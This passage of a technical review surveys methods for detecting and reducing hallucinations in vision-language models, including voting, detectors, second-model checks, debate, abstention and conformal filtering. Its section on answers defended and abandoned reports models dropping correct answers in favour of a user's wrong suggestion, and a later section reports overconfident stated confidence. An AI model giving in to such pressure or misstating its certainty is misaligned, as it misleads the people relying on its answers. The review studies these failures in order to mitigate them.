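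Newer models have the same weakness. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, made 554 pairs of ordinary and edited pictures and tested 16 models on them, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the edited ones, while people's fell from 98.9% to 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on edited pictures, the models gave the usual number. They gave it 64% to 67% of the time when the edit had removed something, such as one leg of a four-legged animal, compared with 22% to 36% when it had added something. Accuracy was higher than in the 2025 study, but that doesn't by itself indicate progress, because the pictures were different and the questions offered four answers to choose from.

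Such pictures are deliberately odd, so they don't show how many everyday hallucinations are equally stable. In Zheng and colleagues' test on ordinary photographs, most false mentions were of objects that appeared in at least two of five answers. An object that appears in only two answers is missing from the other three, so sampling should still expose many of these errors.

### Can a model recognise its own best answer?

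Sometimes the right answer is among the samples but in the minority, and a model that could recognise it would do better than a vote. In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with six small models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Other researchers had trained five of them with reinforcement learning to reason about images. The main tests used 754 geometry questions from GeoQA and 1,000 questions from MathVista, a broader collection of mathematical problems with pictures.

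Each model wrote four answers per question. The researchers compared majority voting with self-selection, in which the same model read all four answers and chose the one it judged best, either with the image in view or without it. These are the accuracies on GeoQA:

| Model | Single answer | Self-selection with image | Self-selection without image | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 13.8% | 16.3% | 15.6% | 16.0% |
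| R1-VL-2B | 26.9% | 28.9% | 28.2% | 30.2% |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7% | 44.6% | 43.9% | 44.2% |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2% | 27.5% | 31.6% | 46.4% |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3% | 44.3% | 46.2% | 52.1% |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1% | 59.9% | 59.8% | 61.9% |

For VLAA-Thinker-7B, voting raised accuracy almost four points above that of a single answer, while self-selection lowered it by four. Wu and colleagues conclude that voting consistently does better than self-selection. Self-selection did better for two models in the table, but only by two or three questions. With eight samples, and on MathVista with either four or eight, voting did better for all five models trained to reason.

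The VLAA-Thinker models tended to solve the problem again instead of choosing one of the four answers, so part of their loss came from not following the instruction rather than from poor judgement.

Wu and colleagues also report that the models check answers better without the image, and take this as a sign that the models make little use of it. On GeoQA, only the two VLAA-Thinker models clearly did better without the image, and the other four did slightly better with it. On MathVista with four samples, removing the image raised R1-VL-7B from 59.3% to 63.8% but lowered VLAA-Thinker-7B from 65.5% to 58.2%.

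These are small models on mathematical tasks, and checking a proof about angles has little in common with checking whether a chair is in a room. On other tasks, self-checking has done better than voting. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Rethink*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on five benchmarks covering everyday photographs, charts, tables, radiology images and science questions. The model averaged 60.49% with a single answer, 61.20% with voting, and 63.62% when it judged its own answer and tried again if it rejected it. Judging one short answer may be easier than comparing four worked solutions.

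### Answers defended and abandoned

Many users check an answer by typing "Are you sure?" in the same conversation. This helps only if the model corrects more wrong answers than it abandons right ones. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. If the question makes the model abandon eight of those (10%), it has to correct eight of the 20 wrong answers (40%) to break even.

Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025), in *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, write that requests to double-check often fail because models justify their first answer instead of reassessing it, citing earlier work on text models. Vo and colleagues' results fit this description. Asking models to double-check raised average accuracy on the edited pictures only from 17.05% to 19.75%.

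Right answers can be less stable than wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenging text models in conversation without offering an alternative answer made them give up correct answers. Neither these challenges nor asking again corrected wrong answers.

A wrong suggestion from the user can do more damage. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, gave five multimodal models questions about clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs that invite social stereotypes. They kept the questions each model had answered correctly, then had the user propose a wrong answer in one of five ways, from a bare statement to an appeal to authority. In one setting, the suggestion came with the question in a new conversation. In the other, it came as a reply to the model's own correct answer. The table gives the average share of correct answers that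 changed to the user's wrong one:

| Model | New conversation | Reply to the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 36.9% | 10.8% |

Some of these answers might have changed if the question had just been asked again, especially for the pathology questions, where the wrong answer was the opposite of the right one. But the wording made too much difference for chance to explain all the changes. In a new conversation, a bare statement of the wrong answer succeeded 57.9% of the time on average, compared with about 24% when the user stressed their own certainty.

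*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It tested eleven challenges on text questions, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately.", and found that the model gave in more often to aggressive ones. But none of the eleven named a different answer, while every suggestion that Islam and colleagues tested did. Tone may matter most when the user doesn't suggest a specific answer.

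### Making the second look different

In a new conversation, the model has no earlier answer to stay consistent with. A suggestion that the user types into the new prompt can still influence it, as the figures for new conversations show. Grok even seems to have accepted the suggestion less often when its own correct answer was still in the conversation. A new conversation can't fix misperception either, because the encoder normally turns the same image into the same vectors each time.

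The check should therefore be neutral as well as separate. "Is there a chair in this image?" is better than "I don't think there's a chair, is there?" R-CoV and LogicCheckGPT go further and leave the object's name out of their later questions. But neutral wording has little effect when the picture itself prompts the error. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal" in their questions, and accuracy hardly changed. Average accuracy rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%, when they warned the model that some images had been altered and told it to count only what it saw.

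Changing the image can do more, because it can remove whatever triggers the familiar answer. When Vo and colleagues removed the background from their edited pictures, average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%. Alzahrani and colleagues kept the parts to be counted sharp and blurred everything else, which added only 4.3 points, perhaps because the model can still recognize the animal from a sharp leg or feather. Someone who wants to count the stripes on a shoe can crop the photograph to the stripes, since context does harm when it suggests a number that the picture contradicts. For checking whether an object is present, however, R-CoV worked better with the whole image.

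Models that can crop and enlarge images don't always do so when it would help. Vo and colleagues tested o4-mini without tools, through the API, and with tools, in ChatGPT. Accuracy rose only from 23.18% to 25.08%, because the model used its tools on just 29.66% of the questions. On those questions, it was right 51.59% of the time. The tools may have improved its answers, but the model may also have used them mainly when it had already detected something odd.

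Another option is to combine several checks. Zhu and colleagues have the model rate its answer under K different instructions and average the ratings. If each rating is right on average, with an error variance of at most σ² and a correlation between errors of at most ρ, the expected squared error of the average is at most:

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

With five independent checks, the limit is 20% of what it is for a single check. If the five checks have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, it is 84%, and adding more checks can't bring it below 80%. Even these figures are optimistic for shared errors, because the formula assumes that the ratings are right on average. If every check is biased towards "there is a chair", their average is biased too.

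Zhu and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-VL-3B support using different instructions instead of repeating one, although the gains levelled off as they added more. Having the model write its own check questions worked less well. On questions about tables, accuracy was 52.76% without a check, 53.66% when the model wrote and answered one check question before judging its answer, and 51.44% when it wrote three. They suggest that the model's uncertainty carries over into the questions it writes. A user can avoid this by writing a few questions, such as one about whether an object is present and one about how many there are, and using them for every image.

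Training can also improve self-checking, but it requires access to the weights. Zhu and colleagues trained models to predict whether their own answers were correct, using questions with known answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then correctly decided whether to keep or reconsider an answer 79.69% of the time, up from 72.32% with prompting alone, and its average accuracy reached 68.63%. It is unclear how much of that gain came from learning to check. In their comparison of training methods, the models trained only to answer have the same scores as the untrained ones on every benchmark. Training should have changed at least some scores, so these rows may repeat the untrained results.

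If a model describes a chair that isn't in the image and then confirms that the chair is there, Han and colleagues have no contradiction to train on. Detecting this error requires information from outside the model, such as known answers or a second model that makes different mistakes. Among the text models that Tan and colleagues compared, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had a self-consistent error.

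## What do object detectors and second models add?

An object detector draws boxes around regions of an image and scores how well each region matches a label. Open-vocabulary detectors, such as Grounding DINO and OWL-ViT, accept any word or phrase as the label, so a user can give them a photograph and the word "chair". A detector doesn't write sentences, so the words "table next to a" can't make it more likely to find a chair. Its results can therefore contradict a VLM that gives the same wrong answer every time.

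VLMs also seem to lose visual information between the vision encoder and the answer. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each image that the question was about. Across six VLMs and three benchmarks, the blur hardly changed the next-token probabilities in 40% to 97% of cases. On 83 such cases, a simple classifier distinguished blurred from unblurred images using each model's encoder output, with 72% to 79% accuracy, yet the model's most probable token changed in only 2% to 11%. This suggests that the language model doesn't use some of what the encoder passes on, though it doesn't prove that the encoder had recognised what the question was about, because the classifier detected blur, not objects.

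Detectors offer less protection against misperception. OWL-ViT, like the vision encoders of many VLMs, learned from pairs of images and text, so if one mistakes a table leg for part of a chair, the other may too.

### Woodpecker's five stages

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Woodpecker*, combined a detector with a second VLM to correct finished answers. Suppose a VLM has described the photograph of the brown dog as "A black dog lies under a table next to a chair." Woodpecker would process this sentence as follows:

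1. Key concept extraction: GPT-3.5 lists the main objects, which are the dog, the table and the chair.
2. Question formulation: a template asks whether each object is in the image and how many there are. GPT-3.5 adds questions about attributes, such as "What colour is the dog?"
3. Visual knowledge validation: Grounding DINO answers the questions about existence and number. BLIP-2, an older VLM that tends to give short answers, handles the attributes.
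4. Visual claim generation: templates turn the detector's results into statements such as "There is no chair." A separate question-to-claim model does the same with BLIP-2's answers.
5. Hallucination correction: GPT-3.5 rewrites the description to match the statements and adds the coordinates of a box after each object.

The base model supplies only its text, so Woodpecker works with black-box access, provided the user can run the other models.

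### Four base models, one final score

The original tests used POPE with 50 images per split and four VLMs from 2023. The accuracies below are for the random split. The error counts are calculated from precision and recall, and cover 150 questions about absent objects and 150 about present ones.

| Base model | Accuracy, plain → Woodpecker | Absent objects reported | Present objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
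| MiniGPT-4 | 54.67% → 85.33% | 38 → 10 | 98 → 34 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 62.00% → 86.33% | 106 → 8 | 8 → 33 |
| Otter | 72.33% → 86.67% | 70 → 8 | 13 → 32 |
| LLaVA | 86.00% → 87.67% | 18 → 5 | 24 → 32 |

The models started 31 points apart and finished within about two points of each other. After correction, each of the four missed 32 to 34 real objects, although mPLUG-Owl had missed only eight before. Most likely, Woodpecker largely replaced the VLMs' answers with Grounding DINO's, and the detector overlooked much the same objects each time. MiniGPT-4's 31-point gain therefore mainly reflects how weak it was before correction.

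LLaVA's results are a better guide to what a reasonably good model could gain. Its precision rose from 87.50% to 95.93%, but its recall fell from 84.00% to 78.67%. Woodpecker removed 13 invented objects but also eight real ones, a net gain of five correct answers out of 300.

With this pipeline, the four models scored between 80.67% and 83.00% on the adversarial split, and each still reported 20 to 26 absent objects. Plausible but absent objects are evidently a problem here too, either because the detector mistakes something else for them or because GPT-3.5 leaves the original error in place.

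Woodpecker's other results depended on the type of claim. On MME, where the maximum score is 200 and random guessing earns about 75, LLaVA's score rose from 95 to 160 for counting and from 78 to 155 for colour, but only from 53 to 55 for position. Yin and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 is poor at judging positions and that GPT-3.5 may not be able to work them out from box coordinates. They also replaced the base model with a program that always says "yes", which is right half the time on MME. Woodpecker raised the program's accuracy to 79.2%.

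### Asking the detector four times

A detector's score depends on the wording of the label, and a high score can come from a patch of background. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, try to deal with both problems. Their method, SSAV, runs OWL-ViT four times per object with different labels, such as "chair" and "a photo of chair", and checks whether the results agree. In simplified notation, the score is:

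S = √(s · ρ · u · d)

Here s is the average of the four top scores, ρ is the share of queries whose best boxes form the largest overlapping group, and u measures how closely those boxes overlap. The last factor, d, measures how clearly the best box beats the second-best and ranges from 0.5 for a tie to nearly 1.

Suppose a real cup has an s of 0.30, all four boxes overlap (ρ = 1), u is 0.8 and d is 0.7, giving a score of about 0.41. An invented chair might have an s of 0.20 and each box in a different place. SSAV then sets both ρ and u to 0.25, and with a d of 0.55 the score is about 0.08. The two scores differ by about 0.33, compared with 0.10 for s alone.

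SSAV deletes objects from captions if they score below a threshold, which requires only the text. This lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_S from 49.4 to 32.8 and its CHAIR_I from 13.8 to 8.2. Deleting the same number of objects at random lowered them only to 43.4 and 12.5, so most of the improvement came from deleting the right ones. But SSAV rejected 464 of 1,569 objects when only 373 were clearly false, so it must have deleted dozens of real ones. It also left some false objects in the captions, which means it deleted even more real ones than the difference between those counts.

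For yes-or-no questions, SSAV combines the detector's evidence with the VLM's preference for "yes" or "no", which requires grey-box access. It raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy on adversarial POPE questions from 79.91% to 83.08%, but lowered it on random ones from 90.33% to 88.54%.

SSAV's score separated real from false objects in LLaVA-1.5's captions with an AUROC of 0.85. That is lower than the 0.90 to 0.95 that Wang and Lai obtained from VLMs' own probability of "yes", though the captions were different. A detector can still help if it makes different mistakes from the VLM. In one test on adversarial questions, adding the detector's evidence corrected 240 of LLaVA-1.5's answers and spoiled 109. Giving the detector more weight corrected more answers but spoiled even more. Recall fell from 84.93% at the best setting to 72.13% at the highest weight.

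On one graphics card, the check increased the time per image by only 16%, from 2.36 to 2.73 seconds, even with four detector calls per object. R-CoV, by comparison, sends the VLM eight more requests per object.

### A second VLM as judge

A second VLM can check claims that a detector can't, such as whether the dog is asleep. The simplest way is to give it the image and a neutral question about each claim, without showing it the first answer. This takes one request per claim. Woodpecker uses BLIP-2 this way, and Yin and colleagues attribute most of the improvement on colour to it.

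The alternative is to show the second model the answer and ask whether it is right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined a related problem with text models by marking other models' answers against those of a judge model. The judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same provider, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. Someone who checks a strong VLM with a weaker one should therefore expect to lose correct claims.

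Some researchers train a model to correct answers. Guo and colleagues list LURE, a trained reviser that targets errors involving rare objects and objects that often occur together, and Volcano, which revises its own answers repeatedly. A separate reviser works on finished text, so training one doesn't require the base model's weights. But revision doesn't always help. In results Ren and colleagues collected on the 60 existence questions in MME, LURE raised MiniGPT-4's correct answers from 47 to 51 but lowered LLaVA-1.5's from 58 to 56.

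Cross-checks can also clean training data. HalluciDoctor, another method in Guo and colleagues' survey, asks several VLMs questions about the statements in a training set and removes the statements their answers contradict. A user could apply the same procedure to a caption, but a false statement will remain if the VLMs make the same mistake.

### Do different developers' models make the same mistakes?

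A second VLM often gets the same questions wrong as the first. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 VLMs from eight families on three sets of questions. On VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday photographs, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families.

Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong. If their errors were independent, the second would be right on 80% of the questions the first got wrong. With a correlation of 0.53 it would be right on about 38% of them, and with a correlation of 0.67 on about 26%. A model from another family is therefore worth choosing, but it catches far fewer errors than a model with independent errors would.

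Some of this correlation arises because certain questions are hard for every model, but figures from Kim and colleagues show that this doesn't explain all of it. When two text models both answered a multiple-choice question wrong in one large dataset, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies, which makes pairing two of the best models less promising.

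Tekin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, report that errors are only weakly correlated between VLMs with different architectures. They used MMMU, a collection of college-level questions, and the best model varied by subject. Differences in specialist knowledge may make a second model more useful on these questions than on everyday photographs.

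Even a majority vote among the five commercial models Vo and colleagues tested would have failed on nearly all the images of animals with an extra leg. Zhang found that VLMs from different families tended to ignore the image on the same questions. In six examples, three models all answered wrongly with more than 99% confidence.

### Voting and debate

Combining many models takes much more computation and adds little or no accuracy. A vote among Bugaud's 17 models, weighted by their accuracy, reached 86.70% on VQAv2, compared with 86.29% for the best single model. On GQA, the vote did slightly worse than the best model, with 64.02% against 64.25%. Picking the best of the 17 answers to each VQAv2 question would have given 95.06%, so for some questions at least one model gave a better answer than the one the vote selected.

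Giving each model family one vote corrected the answers to some questions where the majority had outvoted the best model, but lost about as many points on easier questions. A classifier trained to choose among the answers beat the weighted vote by 0.68 points on VQAv2 and 2.45 on GQA. Tekin and colleagues trained a combination of models that gained 8.09% over the best single model on MMMU, but they used answer probabilities and compared the models' vision encoders, which a black-box user can't do.

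In a debate, models read one another's answers and revise their own. *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a version for driving scenes as a baseline. Three VLMs each write a caption and revise it twice, producing nine captions per image. The last prompt includes an instruction to align the descriptions with the emerging consensus, which could spread an error that several models share as easily as it could remove one made by a single model.

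Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, tested three kinds of debate on six sets of questions about images, covering general perception, mathematics, pathology and reasoning. In the main experiments, all the debaters were copies of the same model. The table gives average accuracy:

| Model | Single answer | Ordinary debate | Debate with different reasoning methods | Adversarial debate |
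|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2% | 47.6% | 48.0% | 39.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 49.7% | 50.9% | 51.1% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.3% | 43.7% | 44.4% | 37.9% |

The cooperative versions used three copies of the model over two or three rounds and gained at most about three points. They need more input tokens because each round repeats earlier answers. Adversarial debate, in which one copy has to challenge the other, made every model in the table worse.

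Mixing different models didn't solve the problem. On three of the image sets, ordinary debate among different models averaged 61.9%, compared with 62.6% for copies of the best model. Only the adversarial version gained from mixing, rising from 46.0% to 49.6%, still far below the others. When Li and colleagues examined 100 failed debates, they attributed 65 to debaters reinforcing one another's errors. In another 17, a debater had given the right answer, but it wasn't selected as the final one.

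*WISE* (2025) is more favorable to debate among different models. It divides them into "solvers", which propose answers, and "reflectors", and concludes that this division helps. Even so, for a single doubtful claim about a photograph, starting with a detector or one neutral question to a second VLM takes less computation than a debate.

### What the tools miss, and what they add by mistake

Detectors are best at checking whether common objects are present. SSAV would accept "The dog is lying on the table" if both the dog and the table were in the picture, because it doesn't check the relation between them. It can't check actions either. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, SSAV removed a nonexistent ball from a sentence about a baseball player preparing to catch it, but it couldn't have checked whether the player was preparing to catch anything.

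An unusual object may reach the detector under too general a name, or not at all. Woodpecker prompts GPT-3.5 to summarise the objects it extracts as general categories, so "a beagle" may become "a dog", and the detector then confirms a dog of any breed. SSAV uses a fixed list of categories and synonyms to find the objects in a caption, so it doesn't check objects missing from the list.

A detector can find a sign but can't verify the text on it. That requires a text-recognition program or a VLM that reads text well, and VLMs vary widely in this ability. Bugaud's 17 models scored between 46.4% and 82.9% on TextVQA, a set of questions that require reading text in images. One method for reducing the influence of large model families improved results on VQAv2 but worsened them on TextVQA, because the largest family contained the models that read text best.

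Object detectors and second models both have difficulty with specialist images. On one benchmark, Zhang stopped using a detector to locate the relevant region because it was unreliable on charts and diagrams. On pathology images, ordinary debate lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 39.6% to 29.4%.

The correction step can put a checker's mistakes into the answer. In its final prompt, Woodpecker instructs GPT-3.5 to make the number of objects match the detector's count. If Grounding DINO finds only one of the two cups in the photograph, a correct "two cups" becomes "one cup". If it labels a table leg as a chair, the invented chair stays in the description with coordinates attached, which makes the error look better supported. The user can at least draw the box on the image and see what the detector found.

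SSAV only deletes objects from captions, so it can't introduce a false one. But it can delete a real object that is small or half hidden, such as a cup. A second cup in the image may make this more likely, because the four queries can locate different cups, and the method treats that disagreement as a sign that there is no cup.

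## When should a doubtful claim be deleted or an answer withheld?

A check might score each claim in a description of the dog photograph, giving higher scores to claims that seem better supported. If the invented chair gets 0.6 and the real bowl gets 0.5, no threshold can remove the chair and keep the bowl. Someone has to decide how many true claims are worth losing to remove a false one, and what should happen to a claim that scores below the threshold.

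### Four ways to handle a doubtful claim

Deletion works best when the rest of the answer makes sense without the claim. A program that deletes a claim must also delete any claims that depend on it, such as "the chair is wooden" when it deletes "there is a chair".

Rewording a doubtful claim as "there may be a chair" keeps the detail and lets the reader decide whether to believe it. That suits someone who can look at the photograph, but not a blind user or a program that fills in a database. It also stops working if half the claims contain "may", because the reader can't tell which are the most doubtful.

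Wang and colleagues suggest that the user retake a poor photograph, but users can't rely on the model to ask for a new one. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three leading VLMs on a benchmark of 2,079 samples that includes unanswerable questions. The models rarely abstained with standard prompts, and simple rules based on confidence did better. The models did abstain when evidence was missing altogether, but tried to interpret degraded or contradictory evidence.

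If the whole answer is one doubtful claim, such as "a bus", deleting it leaves nothing, so the remaining option is to abstain. Abstaining also makes sense when most of a longer answer is in doubt.

### Risk and coverage

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a VLM answers 100 questions, 24 of them wrongly, and a score ranks the answers from most to least reliable. The system could show only the top 20, the top 40 and so on:

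| Answers shown | Wrong answers among them | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 40 | 3 | 40% | 7.5% |
| 60 | 7 | 60% | 11.7% |
| 80 | 14 | 80% | 17.5% |
| 100 | 24 | 100% | 24% |

Plotting risk against coverage for these points gives a curve that rises from 5% to 24%. A useless score would give a flat line at 24%, because withholding answers at random doesn't change the error rate on average. A perfect score would rank all 76 correct answers first, so risk would stay at zero up to 76% coverage. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) summarises each curve by the area under it, and a smaller area is better.

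How readily a system should abstain depends on how harmful its errors are. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) credits the basic rule to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best confidence threshold from the penalty for abstaining. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as no answer, the system should answer only when the chance of an error is below 10%. For a caption in a holiday album, a wrong answer might be only twice as bad, and the limit would be 50%. The rule requires an actual probability of error, which neither entropy nor the share of agreeing answers provides.

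### Abstaining when rephrased questions get different answers

*Consistency and Uncertainty* (Khan and Fu, 2024) uses agreement between answers to rephrased questions to decide when a black-box VLM should abstain. The VLM first answers the original question. A small second model receives the image and that answer, and writes up to five questions that should lead to the same answer. The VLM answers these too, and the score is the share of these answers that match the first.

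Many of the new questions aren't real rephrasings. For a picture of a surfer and the answer "1", they include "how many people are in the water?" but also "what is white on the ground?" Khan and Fu found that agreement still went with accuracy, though least on AdVQA, a set of questions that people wrote to fool models. The error rates below are for BLIP, an early VLM, and follow from the coverage figures in the paper:

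| Questions | Error rate, all answers | Error rate when all five new answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, everyday photographs | over 14% | 8–9% |
| OK-VQA, outside knowledge needed | over 45% | 40–45% |
| AdVQA | over 56% | 50–55% |

This filter is useful on everyday photographs but poor on OK-VQA, where about 40% of the questions pass it and the model still gets more than 40% of those wrong. BLIP's own confidence scores did better on OK-VQA, with a 30% error rate when answering 40% of the questions, but they require grey-box access.

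The paper's main results can look better than this because they measure coverage within each group of questions. At 20% risk on OK-VQA, coverage rises from 25% for all questions to 44% for those with full agreement. But only 40% of questions have full agreement, so that 44% is about 18% of the whole dataset. Requiring full agreement as well as high confidence therefore leaves fewer questions answered than requiring high confidence alone.

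### Looking for more evidence before abstaining

A strict risk limit can make a system almost useless. Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024), in *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, set a 10% limit for BLIP-2 on A-OKVQA, whose questions require common sense and outside knowledge. The system answered fewer than 4% of the questions and withheld 94% of its correct answers.

Their method, ReCoVERR, looks for more evidence in the image before it abstains. In one example, BLIP-2 answers that a floor has tiles in two colours, but with low confidence. When asked which colours the tiles are, it answers "red and white" with high confidence, which supports the first answer. The full procedure works as follows:

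1. If the VLM's confidence in its answer is high enough for the chosen risk limit, the system shows the answer.
2. Otherwise, an object detector and a second VLM describe what is in the image, and a text model writes up to ten further questions per round, for up to ten rounds.
3. The system keeps an answer as evidence only if the VLM is confident in it and if it bears on the original question. To test the second condition, a language model compares how likely the original answer is given the evidence and given its negation.
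4. If the collected evidence implies the original answer with a probability of at least 0.9, the system shows that answer. If it still falls short after the last round, the system abstains.

With a 20% risk limit, ReCoVERR raised LLaVA-1.5's coverage on A-OKVQA from 59.3% to 72.7%, while risk rose from 16.5% to 19.5%. These figures imply that about a third of the additional answers were wrong, so overall risk stayed within the limit only because the original answers were more accurate than required. With a 10% limit, coverage rose from 25.1% to 45.4%, and risk reached 11.3%.

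ReCoVERR depends heavily on confidence scores, so it requires grey-box access. When Srinivasan and colleagues lowered the minimum confidence for evidence from 0.8 to 0.5, BLIP-2's risk rose from 16.1% to 28.4%. A user with black-box access can ask similar follow-up questions but can't filter the answers by confidence, so they should expect more errors.

### Can the model say how sure it is?

A user with black-box access can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well these percentages match the model's accuracy. The study sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighting each group by its size. This average is called the expected calibration error. A model that always states 90% and is right 60% of the time has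 an error of 0.30.

| Model | MMMU-Pro, accuracy | MMMU-Pro, calibration error | MathVision, accuracy | MathVision, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 56.0% | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 52.4% | 0.327 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 51.0% | 0.447 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 43.0% | 0.535 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 40.8% | 0.580 |

MMMU-Pro contains questions from many academic subjects, and MathVision contains math problems with diagrams. Most models were far too confident. On MathVision, GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 43% and a calibration error of 0.535. If all of that error came from overconfidence, its average stated confidence was about 97%. Xuan and colleagues attribute the better results of o3 and o4-mini to their ability to reason with images. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the differences, because o1, which reasons in text, was more accurate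 than o4-mini on MMMU-Pro but worse calibrated.

A low calibration error isn't enough for deciding when to abstain. A model that reports 74% confidence in every answer and is right 74% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence scores don't help identify which answers to withhold.

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the confidence stated by the VLMs they tested depended little on what the models' written reasoning contained. They compared stated confidence with and without access to that reasoning, and tested whether confidence fell when the reasoning contained flaws. A model can write that it should recheck something, reach a wrong answer and still report high confidence. Training for better calibration sometimes made the problem worse. *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic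 Perturbation* (2025) does report that training brings stated confidence about objects closer to accuracy, but an outside user can't retrain the model.

### Setting a threshold with labelled examples

A score doesn't have to be an honest probability to be useful. Conformal calibration uses labelled examples to find a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate, whatever the score. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) applied the idea to text models, and Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, adapted it to VLMs in a method called ConfLVLM. With 99 examples and a target of at most 10% of descriptions containing an error, it works like this:

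1. The VLM describes 99 images of the kind that the system will handle. A language model splits the descriptions into claims, and a person or a stronger model labels each claim true or false.
2. A program scores every claim, with higher scores for better-supported claims.
3. For each description, the program records the score of the highest-scoring false claim. Any threshold at or above this number would remove all the false claims. If there are none, it records the lowest possible score.
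4. The program sorts the 99 recorded numbers from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the threshold.
5. In each new description, the program deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold.

For n examples and a target error rate α, the rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 examples and an error rate of 0.1, that is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the new image comes from the same source as the examples, the number for its description is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, the number is no higher than the threshold, so the program deletes every false claim.

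Suppose the scores in the description of the dog photograph are 0.9 for the dog, 0.8 for the table, 0.7 for the cups, 0.6 for the chair and 0.5 for the bowl. A threshold of 0.65 removes the chair and the bowl. With a threshold of 0.55, the chair would stay, and this description would be one of the 10% that still contain an error.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that at least 90% of filtered descriptions will contain no false claim, on average over calibration sets and new images. It doesn't hold separately for each image or each type of image. Suppose a system describes 900 daylight photographs and 100 night photographs, and 5% of the daylight descriptions and 55% of the night descriptions still contain a false claim after filtering. That makes 45 + 55 = 100 descriptions with a false claim out of 1,000, which meets the 90% target even though the filter fails on most of the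 night photographs. Li and colleagues point out that this could matter in healthcare if the method works less well for some groups of patients.

New cases must also resemble the calibration set. Technically, the new cases and the calibration examples must be exchangeable, which means that the order in which they arrive carries no information. Switching from holiday photographs to X-rays breaks this condition, and so does changing the version of the model. Users of a commercial API should recalibrate whenever the provider updates the model.

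An empty description counts as correct because it contains no false claims. A system could therefore meet any correctness target by deleting everything, so the guarantee is of little use unless we also know how much text remains.

### How much of the description survives

Li and colleagues tested ConfLVLM on 500 COCO images, using 400 to set the threshold and 100 to test it, with GPT-4o labelling the claims. The method needs no token probabilities. They scored how well each claim matched the image with CLIP, which the user can run separately. With a target of 10%, the share of descriptions that contained an error fell from 87.8% to 10.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 49.3% to 9.7% for GPT-4o-mini. The abstract calls the LLaVA-1.5 figure the error rate of claims, but the detailed results show that it refers to whole descriptions.

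The paper shows the share of deleted claims only in charts, but its other numbers allow an estimate. Of every 100 claims by LLaVA-1.5, about 33 were false. ConfLVLM deleted about 31 of these, along with about 60 of the 67 true claims. Of every 100 claims by GPT-4o-mini, about five were false, and the method deleted more than 80 claims to remove four of them. Deleting the same share of claims at random would have removed about as many false ones. CLIP scores were evidently almost useless for GPT-4o-mini's claims, but the guarantee held because a poor scoring method only raises the threshold.

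Filtering with a better score deletes less text. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) scores each claim by the same VLM's probability of answering "Yes", much as Wang and Lai scored objects. This requires grey-box access. With LLaVA-1.5, 25% of descriptions lost every claim, compared with 57% for ConfLVLM. IntroConformal's target is looser, since it limits the average share of false claims instead of requiring descriptions without any. Even so, 91% of its filtered descriptions were free of errors, compared with 90% for ConfLVLM, so the comparison seems fair for this model.

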